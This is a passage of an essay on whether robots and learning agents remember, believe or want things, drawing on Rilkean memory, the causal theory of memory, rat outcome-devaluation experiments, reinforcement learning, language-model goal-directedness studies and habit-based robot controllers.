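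Chella also discusses two robots that adapt more thoroughly. Josh Bongard and colleagues' starfish robot starts by moving its parts at random and reading its sensors. It then uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, to build a three-dimensional model of its own body that fits those readings. It uses the model to search for movements that carry it forward. After it breaks a leg, its old walk no longer works, so it searches again and finds a new one, with a limp. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues' hexapod robot simulates many possible ways of walking and stores them as a kind of map. When one of its six legs fails, it corrects the map by trial and error until it finds a gait that works with the remaining legs. Chella calls each new gait a memory of the damage.

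In all these cases the limp still makes sense, because the leg is still damaged. The Palermo robot has lost only the record of the cause. It is a good test of the word "remember" because the facts haven't changed and the robot hasn't abandoned a goal, either of which would complicate the case.

### Rowlands's runner

Chella takes his idea of memory from the philosopher Mark Rowlands. In *Rilkean Memory*, Rowlands (2015) set out to identify a form of remembering that others had overlooked. He named it after the poet Rainer Maria Rilke, who wrote of memories that "have changed into our very blood, into glance and gesture". A Rilkean memory begins as an episodic memory, a memory of a particular past event as something that happened to oneself. Its content then fades completely. In Rowlands's view, the act of remembering can survive this loss in an altered form, as a bodily or behavioural disposition,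 a mood or a feeling.

His main example, as Chella retells it, is a runner who tears her calf muscles. Her coach advises her to lift her knees higher so that larger muscles do more of the work. She does, and soon has trouble with her knees. She had the same trouble years ago and coped by keeping her knees low. She had since forgotten this, and until the coach's advice, her low knees were the only remaining trace of the old injury.

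There was still a good reason for the runner's habit, but she had no access to it, so she had nothing to weigh against the coach's advice. The robot is better off because its software can still detect the bad joint, which gives it grounds for sparing the leg even without the log.

In *Memory and the Self*, Rowlands explains why this kind of memory doesn't fit the usual categories. It has no content, so it can't be true or false, and it is neither episodic nor semantic (memory for facts). It isn't a skill, since the runner's low knee is not knowledge of how to run. But it is autobiographical in a minimal sense, because it descends from memories of the person's own life. In *PTSD and Rilkean Memory*, Bassford points out that this would require revising the standard scheme, which has no place for autobiographical memory without content that can be brought to mind.

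Rowlands has two main reasons for treating such a disposition as memory. The first is that it developed from an episodic memory, and this origin determines which Rilkean memory it is. The second is that it serves some of the functions people expect of memory. It ties a person to a particular past, and it helps explain why relatives can still recognise somebody with Alzheimer's disease who has forgotten nearly everything. Rowlands compares this with literary style, which can reveal who wrote a few loose pages. Bassford stresses the strength of the claim, which is that the memory became the disposition rather than merely causing it.

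Rowlands writes that a doubter may call these states "Rilkean post-memories" rather than memories, since they would play the same role in his account of the self under either name. The change of name hardly affects his argument, because his subject is what holds a person together over time. It weakens Chella's more, because without the word "memory" his claim is only that past damage affects how a robot walks, which nobody doubts.

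### Objections to Rilkean memory

Michaelian (2018), in *Book Review*, doubts that the runner ever needed an episodic memory. Running hurt when she lifted her knees high but not when she kept them low, so simple conditioning could have changed her gait. Perhaps she had to hold each pain in mind for a moment to learn from it, but that would be short-term memory, whereas episodic memory is long-term and takes time to form. He also questions whether any act of remembering remains, because remembering an event means retrieving or reconstructing some content, and putting one foot in front of the other is a quite different kind of act.

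McCarroll (2017), in *Over and Beyond our Episodic Memories*, is more sympathetic but asks what the new category adds. Philosophers already have a broad notion of habitual body memory, which can come directly from experience. It too has no content, lasts a long time and helps make people who they are. The only difference is that a Rilkean memory must come from an episodic memory, and McCarroll sees no way to test for this once the content is gone. He describes a man with dementia who was grumpy when carers woke him at nine. The man had been a milkman and used to get up at four, and his mood improved once he could have breakfast with the night staff. His preference for early mornings might come from particular mornings he once remembered, or from years of getting up early.

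McCarroll finds a clearer case in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. A company erases all of Joel's memories of his former girlfriend Clementine. In the last memory to be erased, she whispers to him to meet her in Montauk. He wakes with an urge to skip work and take the train there, and he can't say why. No repeated experience could have produced this urge, so it seems to come from that one memory. The case is fictional, but a real disposition this specific to one remembered episode would support Rowlands, because practice and conditioning could not explain it.

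In *Mark Rowlands*, Trakas (2017) concludes that Rilkean memories are only habits and character traits that depend on particular surroundings. Her examples include a curved spine and a bad back, which she traces to the way she sat when writing as a child. If these count as memories, it is hard to see why a worn hip joint would not count as a memory of walking.

By Rowlands's definition, the limp of Chella's robot is not a Rilkean memory, because it does not descend from an episodic memory. Chella grants that the log is a simplified episodic memory, and he writes that the memory of the collision turns into the malfunction of the joint. But the collision caused the damage and the log entry separately, and the joint would be just as faulty if the robot had never kept a log. The runner example does not have this difficulty.

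The purchasing assistant comes closer to meeting that definition if its ranking of suppliers came from the deleted note. Similarly, suppose a robot's planner read the log entry about the collision, reduced the robot's speed near walls, and kept the lower speed after someone deleted the log. The robot's slow walk would then come from a record of the collision.

It would still be doubtful whether the record was an episodic memory. Prescott and Dominey (2024), in *Synthesizing the temporal self*, distinguish episodic memory from *episodic-like* memory, which many animals have and which covers what happened, where and when. Episodic memory also involves a sense of continuing through time and a reference to oneself. A log with times, positions and joint readings covers the what, where and when. Whether it refers to the robot itself depends on how the rest of the software uses it, for example whether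 the software treats the machine that hit the wall as the same one whose next step it is planning.

### The causal theory of memory

In 1966 C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher published "Remembering", which has dominated the philosophy of memory ever since. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out its conditions. Somebody remembers a past event only if:

- they now represent the event, within certain limits of accuracy;
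- they observed it at the time (or, if it was private, like an itch, it was theirs);
- their experience of it was *operative* in producing a state in them, or a series of states, which was in turn operative in producing the present representation.

A factor is operative if it contributes to a result, even if something else would have produced the same result without it. Martin and Deutscher then narrow the causal condition, because an experience can lead to a later representation in the wrong way. In one of their examples, Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, but he can describe the first again after Gray tells him the story. Kent's original experience helped cause this description, since Gray got the story from him, but Kent has relearned the facts and does not remember the event.

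Michaelian and Robins give another example relevant to the robot in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*. Roger goes to a magic show, where a hypnotist leaves him highly suggestible. While he is still in that state, his friend Lane describes the show to him, and he accepts the description. Roger's experience at the show caused his lasting suggestibility, which helped produce his present representation of the show. Yet he isn't remembering the show, because everything he now represents about it came from Lane. Martin and Deutscher therefore require a memory trace with content. They call this trace a "structural analogue" of the event, meaning that it has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate.

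The trace need not be inside the body. Martin and Deutscher imagine creatures that receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. While connected to the box, they remember without consulting it, as people do with their brains. By contrast, a student who burns chemical formulae into his palm with a hot needle, and feels the marks during an examination, remembers only what he inscribed and not what he read in the book. The robot's log is like the metal box if the robot's software draws on it directly whenever it deals with the past, but more like the marks on the student's palm if a separate program has to open the file and read out an entry. So a causal theorist could accept that the robot with its log remembers the collision, provided engineers have connected the two in the first way.

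Without the log, the robot fails the first condition because it no longer represents the collision. Martin and Deutscher interpret representing broadly, and allow that swimming a sequence of strokes might be the best way of remembering a past swim. But the swimmer is repeating some of what she did then, and the robot's limp doesn't repeat any part of walking into a wall.

The condition that the robot observed the event is easier to meet, since its sensors may well have registered the impact. In another of Chella's cases, though, a student dropped one of the robots while it was switched off and wrecked a joint. Chella counts this damage as a Rilkean memory of the fall, although the robot registered nothing. On the causal theory, the robot doesn't remember the fall, just as a patient doesn't remember an operation under general anaesthetic.

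The causal condition fails too, even though the collision caused the limp. The condition requires the limp to be caused by the robot's *experience* of the collision, or whatever in a robot corresponds to experience, and the joint would have bent whether or not the sensors were working. The joint also doesn't preserve the right content. Michaelian and Robins explain that on the classical theory each trace must be distinct from the traces of other events, but years of knocks and wear have combined into a single fault in the joint. If an engineer told the robot that it once hit a wall, and it accepted this because the story fitted its bad leg, it would be in Roger's position. The damage would have helped it accept the story, but the story would have come from the engineer.

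More recent causal theorists no longer require separate stored content for each event. Some think of traces as overlapping changes in a single network, no part of which belongs to one event alone. Denis Perrin's procedural theory does without stored content. It holds that perceiving a scene once makes it easier for the mind to construct that scene again. These theories remove one objection to treating the joint as a trace. But the robot still doesn't count as remembering under them, because they require the trace to help produce a present representation, and the robot has none.

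### Remembering as imagining

Research suggests that people reconstruct the past when they remember it, and that they use the same mental system to imagine the future. One remembered scene can draw on traces of several events. Michaelian infers that there is no sharp difference between a memory that takes some of its content from the original event and one that takes none. On his *simulation theory*, remembering is imagining the past, and it requires no causal link to the particular event. He distinguishes good remembering from fantasy by the reliability of the process.

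Sutton and Windhorst do not go so far, but they give an example that makes the view tempting. A witness sees a crash in poor light and remembers one of the cars as blue, though it was green. Someone she trusts tells her the correct colour, and she eventually remembers the car as green. Under the causal theory, blue is the better candidate for memory, even though it is mistaken, because green came from what she was told rather than what she saw.

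The simulation theory supports calling the limp a memory no more than the causal theory does, since a robot that merely limps imagines nothing. The two theories disagree about a robot with more elaborate software. Suppose engineers delete the log but install a program that reconstructs past events from available evidence, such as the state of the joints, a map of the laboratory and a list of known software faults. The robot then constructs an accurate scene of itself walking into the north wall. A causal theorist would say that it worked out what happened rather than remembered it. On the simulation theory it may have remembered, provided that the program usually gets the robot's past right.

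Chella describes a related possibility, in which a robot with a model of its own body might store all its past movements, damage its leg, and later recall walking through a door before the damage. If it rebuilds the scene with its present body model, it will recall itself limping through the door. Martin and Deutscher would have to treat the limp as an error and decide whether the rest of the scene was accurate enough to count as remembering. Other causal theorists accept some added content as long as part of the scene comes from the original experience. For a simulation theorist, remembering normally involves rebuilding a scene in this way, and here the robot has rebuilt it with a mistake about the leg.

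The simulation theory fits what psychologists have found about human recall. For a machine, though, the causal theory draws a useful distinction between working out the past and keeping a trace of it. A robot that works out its past from general knowledge will do well when the past was typical and badly when it was not, whereas one that has kept a trace can also report unlikely events. If the collision happened because a visitor had moved a cupboard that morning, only a robot with a trace would be likely to mention the cupboard.

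### A dented door and a worn joint

A dent in a car door is also a mark of a past collision, and it may affect what the door does later, for instance by making it stick. Nobody thinks the door remembers the collision, and the obvious reason is that nothing in the car uses the dent. A NAO robot dropped while switched off is in the same position until somebody switches it on.

Chella replies that the robot can report on its own state, whereas an ordinary object cannot. When technicians replaced a broken joint on one of the robots, the diagnostic system identified the new part as different from the old one. Chella treats this identification as a memory of the events that led to the breakage. The ability to report does distinguish the robot from the car door, but the reports concern only the present. The system detects that a part is new or faulty, not what happened to the old part.

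The limp may have two sources. A stiff joint may drag whatever the software does, just as the dented door sticks, and the planner may also shift the robot's weight to the right leg. An engineer can separate the two by repairing the joint and leaving the software alone. If the limp disappears at once, either it was purely mechanical or the planner was responding to the joint's present condition. The engineer can tell which by feeding the planner a false fault signal from the repaired joint and seeing whether the limp returns. If the robot still limps after the repair, even though its diagnostics show a sound leg, the software must have stored the gait. This robot would be the most like the runner, and the hexapod might be such a robot if nothing prompts it to search for a new gait once its leg works again.

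A mechanical description is not enough for a planner that responds to the joint. It spares the leg in walking, turning and getting up from the floor, and it finds a different set of movements for each. Bennett required this kind of variety of the thermostat and did not find it. Attributing to the robot a belief that its left leg is weak explains all of these movements, and lets us predict that it will find some way of sparing the leg in a task nobody has tried yet. The starfish robot is an even better candidate for belief on a representationalist account, because its body model represents which parts it has and can be wrong about them. In both cases the belief is about the leg as it is now, and it survives the deletion of the log because the evidence for it was never stored there.

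### The copied robot and Swampman

Suppose a factory builds a third NAO from measurements of the limping one, with exactly the same joint fault and the same software, but without the deleted log. The new robot limps just as the original does, but it has never hit a wall. Chella accepts that such copying is possible in theory, though hard, because somebody has to reproduce every hardware defect. He compares the result to a copy of a painting, which is still a reproduction however good it is. The comparison may explain why the laboratory would rather keep the original, but it doesn't settle what the copy believes or remembers.

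Both robots have a weak left leg, and both planners treat it as weak. Anyone who says the original believes its left leg is weak should say the same of the copy. Neither robot remembers a collision, but only the original had one and lost the record of it.

This difference shows up if a technician finds a backup of the log and loads it into both machines. The original recovers an accurate record of its own past, while the copy gets a record that presents another robot's accident as its own. McCarroll gives a human parallel. Many people know that a dentist shot a lion called Cecil, and somebody might picture the shooting so often that they come to remember it as something they saw. The event was real and the image may be vivid, but the person isn't remembering it. McCarroll argues that Rowlands, who makes episodic memory depend on how an event appears to the person recalling it, cannot explain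 what is wrong here. The causal theory can, because the person never had an experience of the shooting that could have produced the memory.

The collision is still one of the causes of the copy's limp, because it bent the joint that the technicians measured. As with Kent and Gray, the causal chain leaves the original and comes back into a robot by another route. Some philosophers have asked whether a memory could pass from one person to another along such a chain. Anyone who thinks it could might accept that the copy with the backup remembers the collision "from the inside" without having been there.

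Donald Davidson removed even that connection in a 1987 thought experiment. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He also held that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, because he lacks the history of dealing with the world that gives words and thoughts their content.

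Many philosophers find it much harder to deny that Swampman has beliefs than to deny that he remembers Davidson's friends. If he steps round a chair, the belief that there is a chair in front of him explains the step as well as it would have explained Davidson's. As with the assistant whose supplier code an engineer mistyped, the answer depends on the theory of belief. A dispositionalist would say that Swampman has beliefs from the start, while a representationalist who ties content to history may have to agree with Davidson that he has none until he has learned something for himself.

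Swampman's robot counterpart is a new NAO that leaves the production line with a misaligned joint, which happens to match the Palermo robot's fault exactly. Swampman is entirely an accident, but only the fault is accidental in the new robot, because engineers designed its planner to detect faulty joints and work around them. Its internal state therefore has a function even on the representationalist's account, and it can believe that its left leg is weak although it has never been injured. It will behave in future just as the Palermo robot does without its log, but its limp has a different explanation. To prevent more limps, an engineer has to correct both the software that drove the Palermo robot into a wall and the assembly of the new robot's leg.

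## A learning agent that works for a reward that has lost its value

The Palermo robot's limp outlasted the record of the collision, but it still made sense because the leg was still weak. An agent that learns from rewards may keep doing something that no longer gets it anything worth having. Suppose an animal learns to press a lever for food and later comes to find the food disgusting. If it keeps pressing, it may still want the food, have come to want the pressing itself, or want nothing at all. Psychologists narrow down these explanations with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless after training and see whether the animal stops doing what earned it.

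### Rats that have gone off their food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by pairing that food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but delivered no food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

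The illness never followed a lever press, so it could not have punished pressing. Because no food arrived during the final test, the rats could not have learned then that the lever now produced something nasty. Later tests confirmed that the control group had an aversion of about the same strength, so a general effect of illness does not explain the difference either. The remaining explanation is that the rats had learned which food the lever produced and pressed less because they no longer wanted it. On Edward Thorndike's older theory, a reward only strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the rats should have pressed as much as before.

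Psychologists call an action goal-directed if it depends on the expected outcome in this way. Drummond and Niv (2024) mention another sign, which is that the rat stops pressing when pressing no longer leads to the food.

Rats do not always pass the test, particularly after long training. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one of two levers depending on a signal. Some then acquired an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had earned, and ate far fewer of them. In the test without food, these rats pressed the correct lever as often as rats without the aversion. They pressed less only when the pellets returned. Psychologists call this a habit because the situation triggers the behaviour whatever its outcome is now worth.

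The rats in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* also kept pressing after devaluation, but they went to the food tray less often, so they had evidently learned that the food was bad. It would be odd to say that these rats pressed because they wanted the food. One group, given a drug that blocks certain dopamine receptors, kept pressing at the normal rate even when food came again.

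A rat may also keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food is bad. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which rats became ill once after drinking sucrose. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. However, Robert Rescorla found that rats could press less without a second taste.

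Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After a single illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as often as before. In another experiment, the rats performed the first action less once they had tasted the sucrose again. Before tasting it again, a rat may well have still wanted the sucrose, because it hadn't yet learned that it would dislike the taste. A rat must therefore have had a chance to learn what an outcome is now worth before its persistence can show that it isn't working for that outcome.

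### Two agents and two levers

*Reinforcement learning* is a branch of AI in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) divides its methods into two broad classes. A *model-based* agent learns what each action leads to and how rewarding each result is, and uses both to calculate an action's value when it has to choose. A *model-free* agent stores a value for each action and looks it up. Looking up a value takes little computation, but Kool et al. (2018) point out that the agent has to relearn it through experience when the world changes.

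Suppose an agent of each kind has learned to choose between two levers. The left lever delivers one food and has a value of 1.0, and the right lever delivers another and has a value of 0.4, so both agents press left. An experimenter then makes the left lever's food worthless and lets both agents discover this by sampling the food away from the levers.

The planning agent works out the value of the left lever by multiplying the chance that it delivers the food (1) by what the food is worth (now 0). The result is 0, which is less than the right lever's 0.4, so the agent presses the right lever next.

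The value-storing agent still has 1.0 stored for the left lever, because sampling the food elsewhere did not change that number. It changes the number only after a press, by this rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received − old value)

The full rule that Carvalho and colleagues give also adds the value of the next situation, but here each press ends the trial. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 0, each press on the left multiplies the stored value by 0.9. After *n* presses the value is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 0.43 after eight presses and 0.39 after nine. If the agent always presses the lever with the higher value, it presses left nine times and switches on the tenth.

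The agent would also have pressed left nine times if its food had kept its value and the experimenter had merely stopped delivering it. It responds to the missing rewards, not to the devaluation. Pressing declines in any test without food, so Adams and Dickinson needed to compare their rats with a control group to tell whether the rats took account of the food's value. If the experimenter also switched off the agent's learning during the test, the agent would keep pressing left forever.

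The number of presses is a poor measure of how much the agent wants anything. Starting from the same stored values, it would press left twice with a learning rate of 0.5 and 92 times with a learning rate of 0.01. If the lever delivered food so unpleasant that each press earned a reward of −1, the agent would switch after four presses. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* behaved similarly when the pellets returned.

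The agents are a simplified model of what happens in rats. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2005 theory by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever currently gives the more certain estimate. Stored values take a long time to become accurate, which would explain why rats tend to press out of habit only after long training. The essay *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* objects that neuroscientists borrowed this division from AI, where it is useful, without good reason to think it fits the brain. Even if the objection is right, the division applies to artificial agents, because engineers can build either kind.

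### Stored predictions of future states

An agent can also store something in between, the *successor representation*, which is how often it expects to reach each later state from its present one, with less weight on visits further in the future. It separately records how rewarding each state is, and multiplies the two to get a value. In the lever example, it has stored that the left lever leads to the first food. When it learns that this food is worth nothing, it multiplies by 0 and switches levers at once, as the planning agent does.

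The planning agent and the agent with stored predictions behave differently if the experimenter changes where an action leads. Suppose each lever opens a hatch with food behind it, and the experimenter swaps the foods, so the good food moves from the left hatch to the right. Each agent then visits the hatches without pressing a lever and finds the good food behind the right one. The planning agent combines this with the fact that the right lever opens the right hatch, and presses right. The agent with stored predictions still has a record that the left lever leads to the good food, so it presses left.

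Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to study people in 2017, as Carvalho and colleagues report. Participants learned that one sequence of three images ended in $10 and another in $1. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, in which either the two rewards or the two final images had changed places. Either change should have made them prefer the start of the sequence that used to end in $1. An agent that only stored values would have kept its old preference after either change, while an agent with a full model would have switched. People adapted to both changes, but significantly better when the rewards had moved. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

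A person or machine can pass the usual devaluation test while relying on an outdated record of which actions lead to which outcomes. Passing shows that the agent takes the outcome's current value into account, but not that it would notice if its action had stopped producing that outcome.

### The nine presses

The value-storing agent presses left nine times after its food has become worthless, but this doesn't have to mean that it still wants the food. Suppose it has also learned a value for eating from a bowl, and that value fell when it sampled the devalued food. If someone puts a bowl of the food next to the levers, the agent ignores it and keeps pressing the lever that used to deliver the food. The rats that visited the tray less but pressed as before behaved similarly. An interpretationist looks for the desires that best predict everything the agent does, and a desire for the food wrongly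 predicts that the agent will eat from the bowl. A dispositionalist would also conclude that the agent doesn't want the food, since a tendency to bring food about is only part of the pattern typical of wanting it.

The agent doesn't seem to value pressing the lever for its own sake. Such a preference would fit the nine presses, but it wouldn't explain why each press without a reward makes the next one less attractive. The agent would also keep pressing left indefinitely if the lever delivered water or anything else that produced a reward of 1.0.

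A representationalist can describe this better. The stored number is an estimate of how much reward a press on the left lever will bring. It was accurate during training but is wrong now, and the learning rule exists to correct such errors. The number meets the standard that Millière and Buckner describe, because it carries information about the lever's reward and the agent uses it in dealing with the lever. On this view, the agent falsely believes during the nine presses that the left lever brings a large reward. It has no belief that the lever delivers a particular food, because nothing in it represents the food as the result of a press. It can therefore "know" that the food is bad and press anyway without contradicting itself.

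To act on such a belief, the agent also needs something like a desire. The only candidate is its rule of choosing the action with the highest value, which amounts to a desire for reward in general. A functionalist might accept this, because the rule turns estimates into actions, which is part of what a desire does. A stricter representationalist would not, because the agent doesn't represent reward as something to be obtained. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* draws a similar contrast between selecting actions by their expected long-run value, as such agents do, and selecting them because they serve current needs and desires.

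The agent can also be described without any desires, as a system in which the lever's stored value is falling. This description predicts that the agent will switch after exactly nine presses, which no attribution of beliefs and desires can do. For an agent with two levers it also leaves nothing unexplained, and under Bennett's unity condition it would be the better description. The case is less clear for a larger agent. Under the full learning rule, the lever's value spreads back to the places from which the agent can reach it, so an agent in a maze may approach the lever along many different routes. Saying that it is trying to get to the lever then covers a variety of movements, though it would still be wrong to say that it is trying to get the food.

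### The same presses for different reasons

If the value-storing agent isn't pressing to get the food after devaluation, it wasn't doing so during training either, because its way of choosing never changed. But once the value-storing and planning agents had settled on their values in training, both pressed left on every trial, so nobody could have told them apart by their presses.

An account of desire based only on actual behaviour implies that the two agents wanted the same thing during training. Dispositional accounts also count what an agent would do in other circumstances, so they imply that the planning agent wanted the food and the value-storing agent did not, even if no experimenter ever makes the food worthless. The two programs really differ, and the difference leads to different predictions about what will happen if the food goes bad. This is a reply to the objection that a difference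 that never shows is no difference in what the agents want.

A rat may press a lever to get food after moderate training and out of habit after long training, at much the same rate. At some point its pressing stopped depending on the food, though each press may have looked like the one before. The same could happen to a purchasing assistant. A year of orders to the same three firms shows which firms it chose, but not whether it would still choose them if the quality it first chose them for no longer mattered.

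An observer therefore has to change something and watch what happens, usually more than once. With the hatches, for example, an agent with stored predictions passes the devaluation test but fails when the foods change places. Each test rules out some rival explanations, but no finite set of tests can rule out all of them.

### A devaluation test for language models

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, designed a devaluation experiment for an artificial agent and discuss how it could be applied to language models. They published the design in November 2026 but have not run the experiment. They are interested in compulsive behaviour. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes that experimenters have told them are worthless more often than people without the disorder do. This may be because their goal-directed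 control is weak or their habits are too strong.

In the proposed experiment, researchers would train an agent by rewarding its responses to certain cues. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time. They would then devalue an outcome, either by telling both copies that it had become worthless or by cutting its reward to zero in a separate phase and letting them discover the change. Finally, they would test both copies without feedback, so that neither learned anything during the test.

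If the agent keeps responding, three further results should show why:

- *Length of training.* If goal-directed control is weak, the copies should persist to a similar degree. If habit is too strong, only the copy with long training should persist.
- *Knowledge.* An agent with weak goal-directed control should do badly when asked which response earns which outcome. An agent with excessive habits should know.
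- *Silencing.* If the researchers switch off the internal pathway that links cues to responses, an agent with excessive habits should begin to take the outcome's value into account. An agent with weak goal-directed control should not.

The value-storing agent with the two levers would match the pattern for weak goal-directed control. It keeps working for the devalued food after both short and long training, it has no record of which food each lever delivers, and without its stored values it would have no basis for choosing between the levers.

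Unlike a rat, a language model has been trained on text that describes habits and how people behave in such experiments. If it stops responding when told that an outcome is worthless, it may only be continuing the text in a likely way. Schulz and Scheuber therefore want to include a *told copy*, which reads a description of the training history but doesn't go through the training. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the description. They put most weight on the silencing test because it changes the model's internal workings while the text stays the same. But the test needs a model whose habit and planning components researchers can tell apart, and Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that current models rarely allow this.

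### What researchers have tested so far

Researchers have already run other tests of whether language models pursue goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuing a goal that it has been given. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

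Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 centimetres on average, full use of its abilities would give 18, and it manages 17, it scores two thirds. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it separately on parts of the task, such as working out the height of a block from imprecise measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, all since replaced by newer ones. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most did not use their abilities fully. Everitt and colleagues also considered using the number of repeated measurements as a sign of persistence towards a goal, but warned that a model can get stuck repeating the same output, so here too persistence alone does not distinguish deliberate effort from habit.

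They came close to devaluing the outcome through an instruction when they told one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", and its performance fell. This may show that its effort depended on whether the result mattered, but the model may also have interpreted the remark as a hint to do badly. The instruction also devalued the whole task, whereas Adams and Dickinson devalued one food and kept the other as a comparison.

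In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. They gave it a series of text grids, which measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from open spaces to mazes. The model was shown the whole grid and had to move one step at a time to a goal square.

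The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start with the goal, without making the tasks easier or harder. None of these changes made a significant difference. The model therefore seems to have been heading for the goal rather than repeating moves that suited one layout.

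Other versions of the grid contained a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. Only about 3 in 100 of its moves were not the best available, and 75% of those went towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, the model collected it 67% of the time.

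Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys help people make progress in games. If so, its attraction to the key has outlasted its reason, much as the value-storing agent's attraction to the left lever did. The experiment is not a devaluation test, because the researchers did not train the model to fetch keys before making keys useless. They also didn't vary how much training it had with keys, so the results can't show whether a habit was forming.

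To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activity and trained small separate networks, called *probes*, to predict each square's contents from it. Before the model reasoned about its move, the best probe got about 70% of squares right. It placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average, even on the largest grids, but it often missed walls. After the reasoning, a probe recovered less of the map but predicted the next move more accurately, at 66% compared with 42%.

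The probe's maps also helped to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's map. In those cases the model may have been pursuing the goal with a false belief about where things were. But some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance, and the model's moves generally matched the real grid better than the decoded one.

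Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model's own position was different. This worked only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in single layers at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes show that the model carries information about the goal, but a representationalist also requires the model to use that information. So far there is little evidence that the model uses the particular activity that the probes read.

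## Robots that return to what is familiar: habit and attachment

The value-storing agent with the two levers eventually stops pressing the wrong one, because each unrewarded press lowers that lever's value. Some robots receive no rewards and repeat a movement only because they have made it before, which can look like a preference. Other robots stay close to whatever was in front of them when somebody first switched them on, which looks more like attachment.

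### A controller made of past movements

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, describe a program that steers a simulated robot based on the robot's past behaviour. They compare it to a path across a field. Walking wears down the grass, which makes other people more likely to take the same route, and the grass grows back where nobody walks.

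The robot's sensor readings and motor settings at a given moment make up its *state*. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a state of two numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As the robot moves, the program records its states in *nodes*, adding a new node when few existing ones are near the current state. Each node holds a position *p* (the state the robot was in), a velocity *v* (how fast each reading and setting was changing) and a weight *w*, which starts at 0.

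A node matters only when the robot's present state is close to the recorded one. The program measures this closeness as

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 r²))

where *r* is the distance between the two states. The result is 1 if they are identical, 0.15 if they are 0.05 apart and almost 0 if they are 0.1 apart. The node's weight then changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

A neglected node loses one unit of weight per unit of time, and a node gains up to nine while the robot is in that node's state. A node's strength is 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025w)), where w is its weight. A new node has a strength of 1, which falls to about 0.15 if the robot neglects the node for 1,000 time units.

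Finally, the nodes set the motors:

rate of change of the motors = Σ [strength × d × (v + a)] / Σ [strength × d]

The program uses only the motor part of *v + a*. The velocity *v* makes the robot repeat what it did last time. The term *a* pulls it back towards the recorded state if it has strayed, but leaves out any pull along *v* because that would interfere with the recorded movement. The formula is a weighted average, so a node's strength matters only relative to its neighbours'. Suppose two nodes are equally close and the pull is negligible. A new one records the motor speeding up by 0.1 per time unit, and one neglected for 1,000 time units records it slowing down by the same amount. The motor then speeds up by about 0.07.

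### What the robots did

In the simplest experiment, a training program drove a robot back and forth on one side of a lamp for 20 time units. When the nodes took over, the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same distance and speed. Egbert and Barandiaran later put it back at its starting point, and it soon resumed the same movement.

The experimenters then trained robots with two wheels and two light sensors for 100 time units each. One training program drove the robot straight to the light, another made it weave from side to side on the way, and a third made it turn away. Every 50 time units, during training and afterwards, the experimenters moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random settings. The robots kept to what they had learned, including the weaving. The nodes from training would eventually have lost nearly all their influence if the robot had not revisited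 the states that strengthened them. They lasted because they kept steering the robot back into those states.

In a third experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They gave it 5,000 randomly generated nodes, and it developed five repeated patterns, one of which was a square with rounded corners around the light. Robots with other random nodes developed patterns that kept them away from the light.

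The trained robots are a clear case of behaviour that has outlasted its reason. They began to approach the light because a training program made them, and that program has stopped running. They continue only because they have kept repeating the pattern. Nothing rewards them for arriving, so outcome devaluation cannot be applied because there is no outcome to devalue.

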